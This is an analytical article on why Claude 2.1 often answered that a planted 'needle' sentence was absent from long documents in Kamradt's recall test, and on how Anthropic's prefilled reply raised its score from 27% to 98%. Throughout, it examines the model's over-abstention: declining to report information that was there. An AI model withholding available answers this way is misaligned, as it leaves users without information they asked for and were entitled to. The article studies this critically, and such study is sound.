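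In the errors that occurred only with the San Francisco needle, the models recommended attractions from their training data, such as Alcatraz and Fisherman's Wharf, despite the instruction to use only the text. Unlike a random number, Kamradt's needle therefore competes with what a model learned about a famous city in training. However, Llama 2 13B, a much smaller model from Meta, did slightly better on San Francisco than on the invented town. In some of its failures, it replied that the text did not mention the place at all, much as Claude 2.1 did.

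Machlab and Battle did not test Claude 2.1, so their figures cannot be used to correct its score, but the figures do show how much a score depends on the details of the test. Kamradt's GPT-4 Turbo run averaged about 93%, going by the values on his chart. Machlab and Battle's run averaged 25 points lower with the same needle and essays by the same author. They used a later release of the model, a different system message, and a question that asked for the "best" thing to do instead of the "most fun".

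An earlier experiment suggests that the problem may have predated Claude 2.1. On 9 November 2023, the day after Kamradt's GPT-4 run, LlamaIndex, a company whose software connects language models to documents, hid a sentence in Uber's annual report saying that Jerry's favourite snack was Hot Cheetos. *Stress-Testing Long Context LLMs with a Recall Task* reports that, of eleven positions tested, Claude 2 named the snack only when the sentence was at the very end. At the other ten, it replied that it did not have enough information. GPT-4 Turbo answered correctly at eight of the eleven.

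The report came to about 291,000 tokens, more than either model could take in, so the software gave the model one piece at a time and asked it to refine its previous answer after each. The test therefore didn't cleanly measure either model's context window, because a model could find the snack in an early piece and drop it from its answer after reading a later one. When LlamaIndex combined the pieces differently, GPT-4 Turbo's correct answers fell from eight to two. The grader, again a version of GPT-4, also gave a 1 to seven of the ten responses in which Claude 2 declined to answer and a 2 to the other three, although all ten meant essentially the same thing.

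Anthropic's *Model Card Claude 3 Addendum*, which accompanied Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, later reported much higher recall for Claude 2.1, averaging 94.5% over all lengths and 92.7% at 200,000 tokens. These results come from a modified version of the needle test, so they do not overturn Kamradt's. They do rule out one simple explanation of his chart, that Claude 2.1 was generally unable to use information from deep inside a long text.

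Chroma's *Context Rot*, a study of 18 models including Claude 4 and GPT-4.1, reports that newer models achieve near-perfect scores on the test. It also found that the models became less reliable on other simple tasks as the input grew longer. A perfect needle score therefore would not have shown that Claude 2.1 could use all 200,000 tokens equally well.

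## Why did Claude 2.1 say that the answer was not in the document?

Two causes probably worked together. Claude 2.1 was worse at detecting the planted sentence when the text was long and the sentence was deep inside it, and Anthropic's training had made the model quicker to decline when the evidence was weak. This is an inference from several incomplete tests.

Anthropic published a typical reply in which Claude 2.1, asked for the most fun thing to do in San Francisco, wrote that "the essay does not provide a definitive answer". *Anthropic Claude Rated for Incorrect Answers and False Claims*, a flyingpenguin blog post critical of the company, quotes this reply. The word "definitive" doesn't show whether the model overlooked the sentence about the sandwich or found it and treated it as insufficient.

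Anthropic's explanation was that training against unsupported answers had made the model wary of a sentence that looked out of place. Alternatively, the model may have failed to find the sentence, since language models are known to miss facts in the middle of a long input. Critics of the test blamed its question, which asked for the "most fun" thing when the needle named the "best". It is also possible that models decline more often as their input grows, whatever it contains. These explanations lead to different predictions:

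| Explanation | If the sentence belongs to the document | As the text gets longer | For Claude 2.0 on the same test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training made the model wary of out-of-place sentences | It answers | No change, because the needle is equally out of place | Fewer declined answers |
| The model overlooked the sentence | It misses this sentence too | More misses, mainly in the middle | Similar results |
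| The question invited a "no" | It answers if the question matches the sentence | No change | Similar results |
| Length alone makes models decline | It declines here too | More declined answers at every depth | Similar results |

### Training against unsupported answers

Anthropic thought that Claude 2.1's training to avoid poorly supported answers had also made it reluctant to answer from sentences that seemed out of place. The Decoder adds that the training used complex, real-world examples of finding information in long documents. In a real contract or financial report, the sentence that answers a question usually appears near others on the same subject. A model trained on such documents could learn to distrust an answer that the surrounding text doesn't support, even if no one intended this. Anthropic did not describe its examples in enough detail to confirm this explanation.

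Anthropic also ran its own test, in which it added a line declaring 21 November "National Needle Hunting Day" to a legal text. Claude 2.1 would not confirm the holiday when a user asked about it. This caution is partly reasonable, since a lawyer who found such a line in a statute would suspect a mistake or a prank, but the lawyer would still mention it. The most useful reply would have reported the line and said that it looked out of place. If the model only says that the document contains no answer, the user doesn't learn about a line they would want to check.

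Anthropic explained the reluctance tentatively, writing in the passage AI Sidequest quotes that "we believe" it came from either "general or task-specific data" aimed at reducing inaccuracies. If general training was responsible, such as teaching the model to say "I'm not sure" about Bolivian cities, then the same training may have both halved false statements and caused the trouble with long documents. If the data about documents was responsible, Anthropic might have been able to correct it without losing the improvement on factual questions.

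Anthropic could have tested its explanation by training a version of the model without one set of data and running the needle test on it. It published no such comparison, so the explanation remains a hypothesis, though one from people who knew what was in the training data.

When Anthropic released Claude 2.1, it said the model was less likely to conclude that a document supported a claim when it did not. This fits the hypothesis, because a model that merely required stronger evidence would make fewer of those mistakes but would also reject some sentences that did answer the question.

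### Sentences that belonged to the document

The main evidence for Anthropic's explanation is a comparison between planted sentences and sentences original to the text. According to AI Sidequest, Anthropic found that Claude 2.1 did not have the same problems when the answer was a natural part of the text. Dhinakaran and Jolley describe the original sentence as a small detail from one of the essays and write that using it instead of a planted sentence improved results significantly. If Claude 2.1 had been unable to find single sentences in a long text, it should have missed this one too.

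Dhinakaran and Jolley attribute the rise from 27% to 98% to both the new needle and the line added to the prompt. Anthropic, in a passage flyingpenguin quotes, attributes it to the added line alone, "on the original evaluation". The 98% is therefore a score for the planted sentence, not for sentences that belonged to the text.

The comparison also changed two things besides whether the sentence fitted the document. An original sentence usually has others near it about the same people and events, so a question about it matches more of the text than a question about an inserted sentence would. Graham's essays had also been on the web for years, and Claude 2.1 had probably seen some of them in pre-training, so it might have been able to answer without the document. Both differences would have helped even a model that treated odd sentences like any others.

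Tests of other companies' models suggest that how well a needle fits the surrounding text can affect scores even without Anthropic's training. Machlab and Battle's needle about a company's patent suits a collection of essays about startups, while their needle about a sandwich in an invented town doesn't. Eight of the nine models scored higher on the patent needle than on the sandwich needle, and the ninth scored 100% on both. The patent needle was also shorter, which left less for a reply to omit, so fit may not explain the whole difference. Still, the results make it harder to attribute all of Claude 2.1's advantage on original sentences to Claude's particular training.

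Claude 2.1 also had some trouble with original sentences, though less than with planted ones. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's added line improved answers based on sentences that were in context, so the model must have made some mistakes on them before. Plushcap's summary of Anthropic's post gives an accuracy of 90–95% "in some cases" with the added line, but doesn't specify which kind of sentence. If the model had simply trusted original sentences and rejected planted ones, its answers from original sentences could not have improved. The improvement is easier to explain if the model needed a certain amount of support and original sentences usually had more than planted ones.

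### Overlooking the sentence

The Decoder attributed Claude 2.1's results to what researchers call "lost in the middle", the tendency to miss facts in the middle of a long input. The needle had 21 words, or about 28 tokens at the usual ratio of tokens to words. That is almost 3% of a 1,000-token text but only about 0.014% of a 200,000-token text, so the model had far more irrelevant material to pass over in the longest trials.

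This explanation fits the broad pattern of Kamradt's results. Kamradt's slides also show a milder form of the same weakness in GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI had trained separately, so some of the difficulty was not unique to Claude.

But a weakness confined to the middle does not explain why recall near the bottom got worse from about 90,000 tokens, as Kamradt observed in the post that Durner quotes. Simple failure to find the needle also does not fit well with the jump to 98%, because Anthropic's added line did not change the document or the needle. If the model's processing had retained nothing of the sandwich, a different opening to the reply could not have recovered it. The line may have helped the model locate the sentence as well as making it more willing to answer, so the jump does not rule out some difficulty in finding it. The jump does show that the model could usually access the information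 when it declined to answer.

### What Claude 2.0 could find

Claude 2.0 is a useful comparison because it had the same base model without the changes Anthropic made for version 2.1. Running Kamradt's test on both models at lengths up to 100,000 tokens, the limit Anthropic set for Claude 2.0, would show whether Claude started declining to answer with version 2.1. Two other experiments provide partial evidence, but they support different answers.

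The more careful of the two is in Anthropic's *Prompt engineering for Claude's long context window* (2023), published two months before Claude 2.1. Anthropic took a government publication issued after Claude's training data ended, cut it into sections, and had Claude write multiple-choice questions about each. It then combined random sections into documents of roughly 70,000 to 95,000 tokens and placed the section with the answer at the beginning, in the middle or at the end.

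Claude 2 answered 93.9% of the questions correctly with a plain prompt. In the longer documents its accuracy dipped slightly in the middle. Some of the correct answers were probably guesses. A smaller model, Claude Instant, had picked the right option 34% of the time when Anthropic gave it an unrelated section. If Claude 2 guessed equally well, and x is the share of questions for which it found the answer, then

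x + 0.34 × (1 − x) = 0.939,

which gives x ≈ 0.91. Claude 2 could therefore find about nine in ten answers at lengths where Claude 2.1 later missed many needles. This counts against the idea that the shared base model was simply unable to use long texts.

Anthropic's test differed from Kamradt's in three ways, however. Its answers came from passages that belonged to the document. Its multiple-choice options included the correct answer, which could help the model recognise the relevant passage. The model also had to choose one of the four options, so an inclination to decline could not lower its score as it could in Kamradt's test.

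LlamaIndex's experiment with the sentence about Jerry's snack suggests that Claude 2.0 already readily declined to answer, but the software had given it the report in pieces. In several replies, Claude 2.0 said the newest piece was about loan agreements and correctly noted that it didn't mention Jerry, so the model may have been replying only about that piece.

Claude 2.0 named the snack when the sentence was at the very end of the report. The remark about Jerry's snacks was out of place in a financial filing, but that alone did not stop the model from answering. This was one trial with the older model, but Claude 2.1 also answered in Kamradt's test when the needle was easy to find.

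### A question that invited a "no"

Kamradt asked for the most fun thing to do in San Francisco, but his needle named the best thing to do there. The blog flyingpenguin argues that these are different and that Claude was right not to treat them as the same. It gives the example of an amputation, which may be the best thing for a patient without being fun. Read strictly, the essays contained no statement about the most fun thing to do in the city, so Claude's reply that they gave no definitive answer was correct.

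Most people would read the question less strictly. Someone asking what to do in San Francisco would probably count eating a sandwich in a sunny park as an answer. A person who had noticed the sentence would normally mention it, even if they added that "best" might not mean "most fun". A model that replies only that the essay gives no definitive answer is being exact, but it leaves out information the user could use.

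Kamradt had also told the model not to give information from outside the document, so the only acceptable replies were the needle or an admission that it had no answer. If Claude 2.1 followed this instruction more faithfully than GPT-4 Turbo followed a similar one in Machlab and Battle's test, it would have declined to answer when it missed the needle, whereas GPT-4 Turbo might have recommended Alcatraz. The prompt could therefore explain why Claude 2.1 failed by declining to answer, even if it had little effect on how often the model failed.

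The wording cannot explain the number of failures by itself, because it was the same in every trial. A reader who objected to treating "best" as "most fun" would object regardless of the text's length or where the answer appeared in it, but Claude 2.1 almost always answered the question in short texts. GPT-4 Turbo had also answered the same question correctly at every depth in texts of up to 73,000 tokens.

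Changing the words did not remove the problem in other experiments either. Machlab and Battle used "best" in both the needle and the question, and GPT-4 Turbo still failed increasingly often in texts longer than 32,000 tokens. Dhinakaran and Jolley tested Claude 2.1 itself with a random number, so the answer was not a matter of opinion, and its failures followed a similar pattern. The mismatch may have caused Claude 2.1 to miss some answers, but the model failed in much the same way without it.

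### Longer texts and more declined answers

Models from other companies also say that a sentence is missing when it is there. In Machlab and Battle's test, Meta's Llama 2 13B made no errors in texts shorter than 500 tokens. In longer texts, it increasingly got the lowest score, and some of its replies said that the text did not mention the place it was asked about. Llama 2 had not received Anthropic's training, and its limit of about 4,000 tokens was well below Claude 2.1's.

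The same experiment shows that length alone was not enough to lower the score. Over the same range of lengths, Llama 2 13B scored 99.87% on the needle about the patent and 94.09% on the one about the invented town. If longer inputs had made the model do worse regardless of their content, its score on the patent question should have dropped too. The larger Llama 2 70B, which has the same context window, scored above 99% on all three needles. Length seems to have made some sentences harder to use, especially for a weaker model.

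In one version of LlamaIndex's test, GPT-4 Turbo failed nine of eleven trials, each time replying that it could not determine Jerry's favourite snack. This shows that a model can decline for reasons unrelated to Anthropic's data, including the way software divides up a document. All eleven trials used a report of the same length, so they do not show that models decline more often as documents get longer.

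Chroma found that newer models become less reliable on longer inputs, but this finding covers mistakes in general. A less reliable model may just as well give a false answer as decline to answer, and which it does depends on something else, such as its instructions or training.

### Weaker evidence and a stricter threshold

Anthropic's explanation does not fully account for the results, because Claude 2.1's answers depended on both the length of the text and the depth at which the sentence about the sandwich was placed. The sentence was just as out of place in a text of 1,000 tokens as in one of 200,000, and as irrelevant to Graham's essays at the bottom as in the middle. If its oddness alone had made Claude 2.1 decline, the model should have declined about equally often at every length and depth.

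The evidence can be reconciled if Claude 2.1's reluctance and its difficulty in finding the needle are parts of the same process. In this explanation, the needle gives the model some evidence that the document contains an answer, but that evidence is weaker when the text is long or the needle lies deep inside it. The model answers only if its confidence exceeds a threshold, which training against unsupported answers raised. A needle that doesn't fit its surroundings and doesn't quite match the question provides less evidence to begin with, so the model's confidence falls below the threshold sooner.

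An invented example shows how this could work. The odds that the document contains the answer are the probability that it does divided by the probability that it does not. Suppose that moving the sentence from a short text to the middle of a long one divides these odds by 6, and that replacing an original sentence with an out-of-place one divides them by 3.

| Invented example | Odds | Confidence | Threshold of 50% | Threshold of 75% |
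|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original sentence, short text | 36 to 1 | 97% | Answers | Answers |
| Out-of-place sentence, short text | 12 to 1 | 92% | Answers | Answers |
| Original sentence, middle of a long text | 6 to 1 | 86% | Answers | Answers |
| Out-of-place sentence, middle of a long text | 2 to 1 | 67% | Answers | Declines |

At a threshold of 50%, the model answers in all four cases. At 75%, it declines only when the sentence is both out of place and deep inside a long text. Anthropic and Kamradt reported a similar pattern. Claude 2.1 could answer from an odd sentence in a short text and usually from an original sentence in a long one, but it often declined when an odd sentence was in a long text.

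The same account could explain the scattered failures that began at about 24,000 tokens. When the model's confidence was near the threshold for answering, small differences between trials, such as which essay surrounded the needle, could determine whether it answered. In more difficult trials, it would decline more consistently.

*Interesting Research Out of Anthropic on Long Context Prompting*, a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes a result in which placing the needle in the text twice raised GPT-4's recall to 100%. This is consistent with the idea that the strength of the evidence matters, since two copies would give a model more evidence. But they would also give it two chances to find the sentence. If it missed each copy independently 10% of the time, it would miss both only 1% of the time. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether recall improved because the model was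 more confident in the evidence or because it was more likely to find it.

A more general weakness of the reconciliation is that it can fit almost any pattern of failures after the fact, depending on how quickly we assume the evidence weakens and where we set the threshold. A simpler explanation, which also accounts for much of the behavior, is that Claude 2.1 found odd sentences harder to locate in long texts and declined whenever it failed because it was following Kamradt's instruction. If so, training need not have raised any threshold. The jump to 98% is evidence against this simpler explanation, but it isn't decisive, because the added line may have improved the model's search.

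### An experiment to separate the causes

The missing experiment would compare two versions of Claude 2.1 that differed only in whether Anthropic had trained them on the data meant to discourage unsupported answers. Claude 2.0 could stand in for the untrained version, but Anthropic may also have changed the training on long documents between the two models, which could affect the results. The testers would vary the length of the text, the depth of the needle, whether the needle suited its surroundings, and whether the question used the same words as the needle. They would need to record declined answers and false statements separately.

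They would also need trials without a needle. Recall alone cannot separate a model that failed to find the sentence from one that found it and held back. Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, does so by comparing two rates. Let H be the share of trials with a needle in which the model says that the document contains an answer, and F the share of trials without a needle in which it wrongly says the same. The model's ability to tell the two situations apart is

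d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z converts a percentage into a position on the normal, or bell-shaped, curve, measured in standard deviations from its centre. Its reluctance to say yes is

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)].

Suppose that the version without the extra training answers yes in 84% of trials with a needle and 16% of trials without one. These percentages give positions of about 1 and −1, so d′ is 2 and c is 0. The trained version answers yes in 50% and 2.3% of these trials, respectively, which gives positions of 0 and about −2. Its d′ is still 2, but its c is 1. The trained version reports far fewer needles, although it is just as good at distinguishing trials with a needle from trials without one.

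If the reconciliation is right, sensitivity (d′) should fall in both versions as the text gets longer or the needle moves away from the ends, while the training should raise the criterion for answering (c) and leave d′ about the same. If Claude 2.1 failed only because it couldn't find the needle, the training should leave c unchanged. If the wording of the question caused the failures, changing "most fun" to "best" should restore most of the lost answers at every length.

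Only Anthropic could remove the training data, but an outside tester could vary the instructions. The Prompt Index's *Long-Context Reality Check* describes a study in which researchers planted several facts in Balzac's novels and compared a standard prompt with one telling the model not to guess. A tester could do something similar with Claude 2.1 by repeating Kamradt's trials with and without his instruction to avoid outside information, and counting how many refusals became the planted answer and how many became an answer from outside the document, such as Alcatraz.

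## How did one added sentence raise the score from 27% to 98%, and at what risk?

Anthropic began Claude 2.1's reply with words that introduced a quotation, and the model then quoted the planted sentence in cases where it would otherwise have declined to answer. If the added words had no other effect, Claude 2.1 had been declining to report about 72% of the planted sentences it could find. The risk is that a model whose reply already introduces a quotation will produce one even when the document contains no answer. Nobody has published figures on how often Claude 2.1 did this.

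### The prompt before and after

Anthropic kept Kamradt's needle and question and changed only the point at which the model started writing.

| Part of the input | Original prompt | Revised prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Document | Graham's essays with the needle inside | The same |
| Question | "What is the most fun thing to do in San Francisco?" | The same |
| Instruction | Give no information from outside the document | The same |
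| Start of the reply | Blank | "Here is the most relevant sentence in the context:" |
| Usual result | A reply that the essay gives no definitive answer | The sentence about the sandwich |

Developers call this technique prefill. When they send Claude a request from their own software, they can include the beginning of its reply, and the model continues from there, as Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* explains. Anthropic recommended prefill for skipping introductory remarks, forcing a format such as JSON, and keeping Claude in character during role-play.

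The position of the sentence matters. Willison shows it at the end of the prompt, after the label that opens the assistant's turn, so the model processes it as part of its own reply. The same words in the user's message would only be a request. The Decoder suggested that chatbot users could ask Claude to start with the sentence, which should have a similar effect. But Claude would have to write the sentence itself and could still open with "Unfortunately" instead.

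### From declining to choosing a sentence

Because a language model predicts each token from the prompt and the tokens before it, the probability of a whole reply is a product:

P(reply) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × P(token 3 | prompt, tokens 1 and 2) × …

The first token largely determines whether the model declines. The declined reply that Anthropic published begins with "Unfortunately", and few replies that start that way go on to answer the question. Suppose the model gives "Unfortunately" a probability of 70% and gives the other 30% to openings that lead to an answer. It will then decline about 70% of the time, even if it could have quoted the needle perfectly.

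With the prefill, the developer has already written the opening, so it doesn't matter how rarely Claude 2.1 would have written it on its own. The first token the model generates comes after the colon, where a quotation almost always follows in ordinary writing. "Unfortunately" is still possible there, but its probability might now be 1%.

The model then has to pick a sentence instead of deciding whether the document contains an answer. In the last section's invented example, a model declined because it was only 67% confident and its threshold was 75%. A model that has to name the most relevant sentence needs no threshold. It can quote the needle at 67% confidence, or at 20%, as long as no other sentence seems more relevant. Few sentences in a collection of essays about startups seem as relevant to the question as one about the best thing to do in San Francisco.

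Once the model has written the first few words of the needle, the rest is mostly copying. Kamradt had found that Claude 2.1 reliably reported a needle at the very end of a text, and quoting a sentence from deep inside the document puts it in roughly that position, right before the model's answer. The prefill may therefore have helped the model use the needle as well as reducing its reluctance to report it.

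Even so, the model can express doubt after the quotation. Given a similar opening, Claude 3 Opus quoted a planted sentence and then said it looked out of place. Such a reply would still score high on Kamradt's scale.

This bears on flyingpenguin's complaint that Anthropic moved the goalposts by asking for a "relevant" sentence instead of an answer. Anthropic said both scores came from the same evaluation, and there is no sign that it changed the grading. But the prefill changed what the model had to do to succeed. The 98% score shows that Claude 2.1 could point to the needle, but not that it accepted the needle as an answer to the question. Someone searching a contract for a stray clause mostly needs to be pointed to it.

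### An estimate of what declining cost

The two scores allow a rough estimate of how often Claude 2.1 declined to report a needle that it could find. Let d be that share. If the prefill removed all declining and changed nothing else, then 98% is the share of needles the model could find, and

0.27 = 0.98 × (1 − d),

which gives d = 1 − 0.27/0.98 ≈ 0.72. In 100 trials, the model would have reported 27 needles, withheld 71 that it could have reported, and missed 2. By this estimate, nearly all of its failures were over-abstention.

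The calculation treats each score as the share of trials that succeeded. If Anthropic instead averaged Kamradt's marks, which gave a complete failure 1 point out of 10, a score of 27% would mean that Claude reported only about 19% of the needles, and d would rise to about 81%.

A more serious doubt would lower the estimate. If the prefill also helped the model find the needle, then Claude 2.1 could find fewer than 98% of the needles without it. Call the share it could find without help f. The equation becomes 0.27 = f × (1 − d), and the result depends on f:

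| Needles the model could find without the prefill (f) | Share of those that it declined to report (d) |
|---|---|
| 98% | 72% |
| 90% | 70% |
| 75% | 64% |
| 50% | 46% |
| 27% | 0% |

The bottom row shows the case in which Claude 2.1 reported every needle it found and the prefill worked only by improving the search. The two scores alone cannot rule out this case.

### The September 2023 study of quotations

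Anthropic had already tested whether quoting helps a model find an answer. A September 2023 study used multiple-choice questions about a government publication and compared prompts with and without an instruction to copy relevant quotes into a "scratchpad", a part of the reply set aside for working notes. A model could hardly gain on multiple-choice questions by becoming more willing to answer, so if quoting raised the score, it must have helped the model find or use the right passage.

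Most of the tests used the smaller Claude Instant because it had more room to improve. Anthropic first showed Claude Instant only the passage behind each question and discarded the roughly 10% of questions it got wrong. Claude had written the questions and marked some wrong answers as correct, which Anthropic acknowledged as a source of noise.

Anthropic then tried four kinds of prompt: one with no worked examples, one with two examples about general knowledge, such as the boiling point of water, one with two examples about other parts of the same document, and one with five such examples. It tested each kind with and without the scratchpad, with the answer at the beginning, middle or end of the document, and with documents of about 70,000 and 95,000 tokens. This made 48 combinations.

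Quoting helped Claude Instant in every head-to-head comparison, though it slowed responses slightly. Examples from the same document also helped, and five helped more than two, but general-knowledge examples did not seem to help. Combining quotes and examples could make results worse when the answer was at the very end of the document. Anthropic suggested that the examples might have pushed the passage farther from the point where the model had to answer.

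Anthropic tested Claude 2 on only two prompts, the plain one and the one that had worked best for Claude Instant, which combined quotes with examples. Accuracy rose from 93.9% with the plain prompt to 96.1% with the other, so wrong answers fell by 36%, from 6.1% to 3.9%. These two figures don't show how much of the gain came from the quotes.

The study therefore contradicts the assumption behind the 72% estimate, since quoting did more than stop Claude 2 from declining to answer. With the last section's correction for guessing, the better prompt raised the share of answers Claude 2 found from about 91% to about 94%. But a prefill that raised the share of needles found in the same proportion would lower the estimate by only about one percentage point.

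Quoting could have made a bigger difference in Kamradt's test. Claude 2 was already close to a perfect score on the multiple-choice questions, so it had little room to improve. The longest document also had half as many tokens as Kamradt's, and a single odd sentence is harder to find in 200,000 tokens.

Most likely, declining to answer caused most of Claude 2.1's failures, and the prefill also improved its search somewhat. For better searching to account for half of the rise from 27% to 98%, the prefill would have had to raise the share of needles found from about 63% to 98%. That is more than ten times the gain that quotes and examples together brought Claude 2.

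A later paper, *Can Few-shot Work in Long-Context?* (2024), also found a benefit from locating the evidence before answering. The researchers generated question-and-answer pairs from the text the model was reading and added them to the prompt as examples. Performance improved further when they told the model to identify the relevant paragraphs before it answered. Their texts were only 1,000 to 3,000 tokens long, which left much less to search through, so the gain may come partly from the model using the evidence better once it has found it.

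In Dhinakaran and Jolley's replication, which used a random number as the needle, Anthropic's revised prompt removed only 55% of Claude 2.1's misses, compared with 97% in Anthropic's own test. Either the prefill did not stop all the declining, or Claude 2.1 really failed to find many of the numbers. The 72% is thus an estimate for one needle, a sentence about a sandwich, and the share may have been lower for others.

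### Thirty needles and two haystacks

Anthropic later ran a broader version of the test for the Claude 3 model card. For each prompt, it randomly picked one of 30 needles, each with a matching question. One haystack was Graham's essays, and the other was a mix of Wikipedia articles and legal, financial and medical documents. Anthropic ran 20 trials for every combination of length and needle position, ten per haystack, each with a different selection of background articles.

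All the models received the sentence "Here is the most relevant sentence in the documents:". Anthropic wrote that priming them this way "improves recall by reducing refusals", meaning that the models declined to answer less often.

| Average recall with the added sentence | All lengths | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 99.4% | 98.3% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 95.4% | 91.4% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 95.9% | 91.9% |
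| Claude 2.1 | 94.5% | 92.7% |

These results are stronger evidence than the 98%, because they do not depend on one needle or one kind of document. They show that Claude 2.1 could locate a wide range of planted sentences, even in texts that filled its context window. At 200,000 tokens it scored about one percentage point higher than Sonnet and Haiku, two newer models, but that lead could easily be chance. With 20 needle positions, for example, there would be 400 trials at that length, and the margin of error on the difference between two models would be nearly four points.

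In Kamradt's test, which did not use the prefill, Claude 2.1's recall dropped sharply beyond about 90,000 tokens. With the prefill, its recall at 200,000 tokens was less than two points below its average. Longer texts probably did make needles somewhat harder to find, since the model still missed 7.3% of them at full length, but most of the drop in Kamradt's test disappeared once the model had to quote a sentence.

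For this test, Anthropic published no scores from prompts without the added sentence. The table therefore does not show how much the sentence reduced the rate at which models declined to answer, or which of the four models would have declined most often without it.

### When the document contains no answer

The document contained the needle in all of the results above, so a model that always quoted something could only raise its score. Real users often ask about a document because they don't know whether it contains an answer.

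If Anthropic had left out the sandwich sentence and kept the prefill, Claude 2.1 would probably have quoted whichever sentence in the essays seemed most relevant to San Francisco. It might then have added that the sentence did not answer the question, which would be a good reply, or it might have treated a passing remark about the city as a recommendation. It could also have invented a sentence and presented it as a quotation, which is worse because quotation marks make readers less likely to check. A program can catch invented quotations by searching the document for the exact words, but real sentences that the model has misused are harder to detect.

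At the time, one forum member in *Interesting Research Out of Anthropic on Long Context Prompting* called priming a reply very powerful but warned that it could lead to hallucinations. The Decoder doubted that the trick would work generally, since Anthropic might have solved the problem only in the scenario it tested.

Whether the prefill is worth the risk depends on how often documents contain the answer. Let q be the share that do, and let each false answer cost k points, where a correct answer earns 1 and declining earns 0. In documents with the answer, the prefill adds 0.71 correct answers per question, going by Anthropic's two scores and assuming that the model's failures were declined answers. In documents without it, the prefill adds some share e of false answers. The prefill improves the total score if

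q × 0.71 > (1 − q) × k × e.

Solving for e gives the highest rate of additional false answers at which the prefill still pays:

| Documents that contain the answer | A false answer costs 1 point | A false answer costs 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | Any rate | Any rate |
| 50% | 71% | 24% |
| 10% | 8% | 3% |

Someone who knows that the answer is in the text can use the prefill freely. A lawyer checking hundreds of contracts for a clause that only a tenth of them contain should be much more careful. If the prefill made Claude 2.1 report the clause in 20% of the contracts that lack it, the lawyer would get 18 false reports for every 10 genuine clauses.

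### The missing control

To measure that rate, a tester would need four sets of trials:

| | Blank start | Prefilled start |
|---|---|---|
| Needle present | 27% reported | 98% reported |
| Needle absent | No published figure | No published figure |

Anthropic's two scores both come from trials in which the document contained the needle. Trials with no needle and no prefill would show how often Claude 2.1 invented an answer. That rate was probably low, because Anthropic had trained the model not to answer without enough support. Trials with no needle but with the prefill would show how often it invented an answer after the added sentence. The difference between these two rates would measure the risk that came with the rise from 27% to 98%.

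The sensitivity measure d′ from the last section gives an idea of how high the price could be. As before, H and F are the shares of trials with and without a needle in which the model gives an answer. Suppose that with a blank start Claude 2.1 gave a false answer for 1% of documents without a needle. Its ability to tell the two kinds of document apart would be

d′ = z(0.27) − z(0.01) = −0.61 + 2.33 ≈ 1.71.

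If the prefill made Claude 2.1 more likely to answer but no better at distinguishing documents that contained the answer from those that didn't, d′ would stay at 1.71 while H rose to 98%. Then z(F) = z(0.98) − 1.71 ≈ 0.34, so F would be about 63%. The model would give a false answer for nearly two thirds of the documents that didn't contain the answer. Even if its original false-answer rate was only 0.1%, the same calculation gives a rate of about 34% with the prefill.

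These figures are not predictions, because they assume that the strength of the evidence follows bell curves of equal width and ignore the chance that the model would quote a sentence and then reject it. But they make the control more important. If F with the prefill was 5%, the prefill must have helped Claude 2.1 recognise an answer as well as making it readier to give one. If F was closer to 60%, the prefill had mostly replaced one kind of error with another.

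A tester would have to sort the replies, by hand or with a careful grader, into outright refusals to answer, quotations that the model then rejected, and false answers. Some of the documents without a needle should contain a near miss, such as a sentence about the best thing to do in Oakland, because a model is most likely to go wrong on those. Measuring a rate of about 5% to within two points takes roughly 460 trials. At Claude 2.1's price, with texts averaging 100,000 tokens, that would have cost less than $400 for each of the two missing cells.

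### Quotations with permission to find none

Anthropic's general advice on long documents includes a milder remedy. In the sample prompt in *Long context window tips*, from the time of Claude 3, the developer asks the model to list short, relevant quotes before answering the question. The model should write "No relevant quotes" if there are none, and it should say so if the document cannot answer the question.

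This prompt keeps much of the prefill's benefit, because the model still searches before it answers and any quotation still ends up next to the answer. It also separates two decisions that Claude 2.1 seems to have made together: whether a sentence is relevant and whether it settles the question. The needle about the sandwich is plainly relevant to a question about San Francisco, even to a reader who thinks "best" does not mean "most fun".

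An Anthropic tutorial, which Willison quotes, gives an example in which the answer is missing. The question asks how many subscribers a company called Matterport had on the precise date of 31 May 2020. The prompt tells Claude to pull out the most relevant quote and consider whether it answers the question. According to the tutorial, Claude correctly notices that the quote does not. This one example gives no error rate, but it shows that asking for a quote need not lead to a false answer when the prompt also asks Claude to check whether the quote answers the question.

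The milder remedy's weakness is that it gives a reluctant model another chance to decline. Claude 2.1 could have written "No relevant quotes" as easily as "Unfortunately". Anthropic published no score for Claude 2.1 on the planted sentence with this prompt, so it is unclear how much of the rise to 98% would have remained.

For documents of more than 20,000 tokens, Anthropic's *Reduce hallucinations* guide still recommends having Claude extract exact quotes before doing anything else, and state "No relevant quotes found" if it cannot find any. The guide also suggests having Claude look for a quote to support each claim after it writes its answer, and remove any claim without one.

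### Which Claude models still accept a prefill

Developers can no longer use the December 2023 trick on most Claude models. According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, the company stopped supporting prefilled replies with the Claude 4.6 models and Claude Mythos Preview, where a request that includes one fails with an error. Earlier models still accept a prefill. Going by the dates in Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were still available on the company's own platforms in early December 2026, and Anthropic will retire Opus 4.5 on 22 January 2027. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for some of the services through which they offer Claude.

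According to Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response*, prefill did not work with extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons in writing before it replies, even on models that otherwise accepted prefill. Thinking is always on in several of the newest models, including Claude Fable 5.2.

Anthropic says it dropped prefill because its models have become more intelligent and better at following instructions. It lists avoiding unnecessary refusals among prefill's old uses, and now considers a clear request in the user's message enough for that. For Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic's *Migration guide* recommends putting instructions in the system prompt, the standing directions a developer gives before the conversation starts. For long documents, Anthropic still advises asking for relevant quotes first.

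All of these replacements are requests, so the model writes its own first token and can still decline. They are therefore safer than a prefill when the document doesn't contain the answer, but less certain to work on a model as reluctant as Claude 2.1. Developers have one stronger option left, because Anthropic still allows them to write the assistant's earlier messages in a conversation. They can invent an earlier exchange in which Claude answers another question about the same document by quoting it first, much like the examples that helped in the September 2023 study.

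Anthropic retired Claude 2.1 on 21 July 2025, and requests to retired models fail. The company has promised to preserve the weights of its old models and hopes to make them publicly available again at some point. Outsiders can run the missing control on Claude Haiku 4.5, but until then probably only Anthropic can run it on Claude 2.1.

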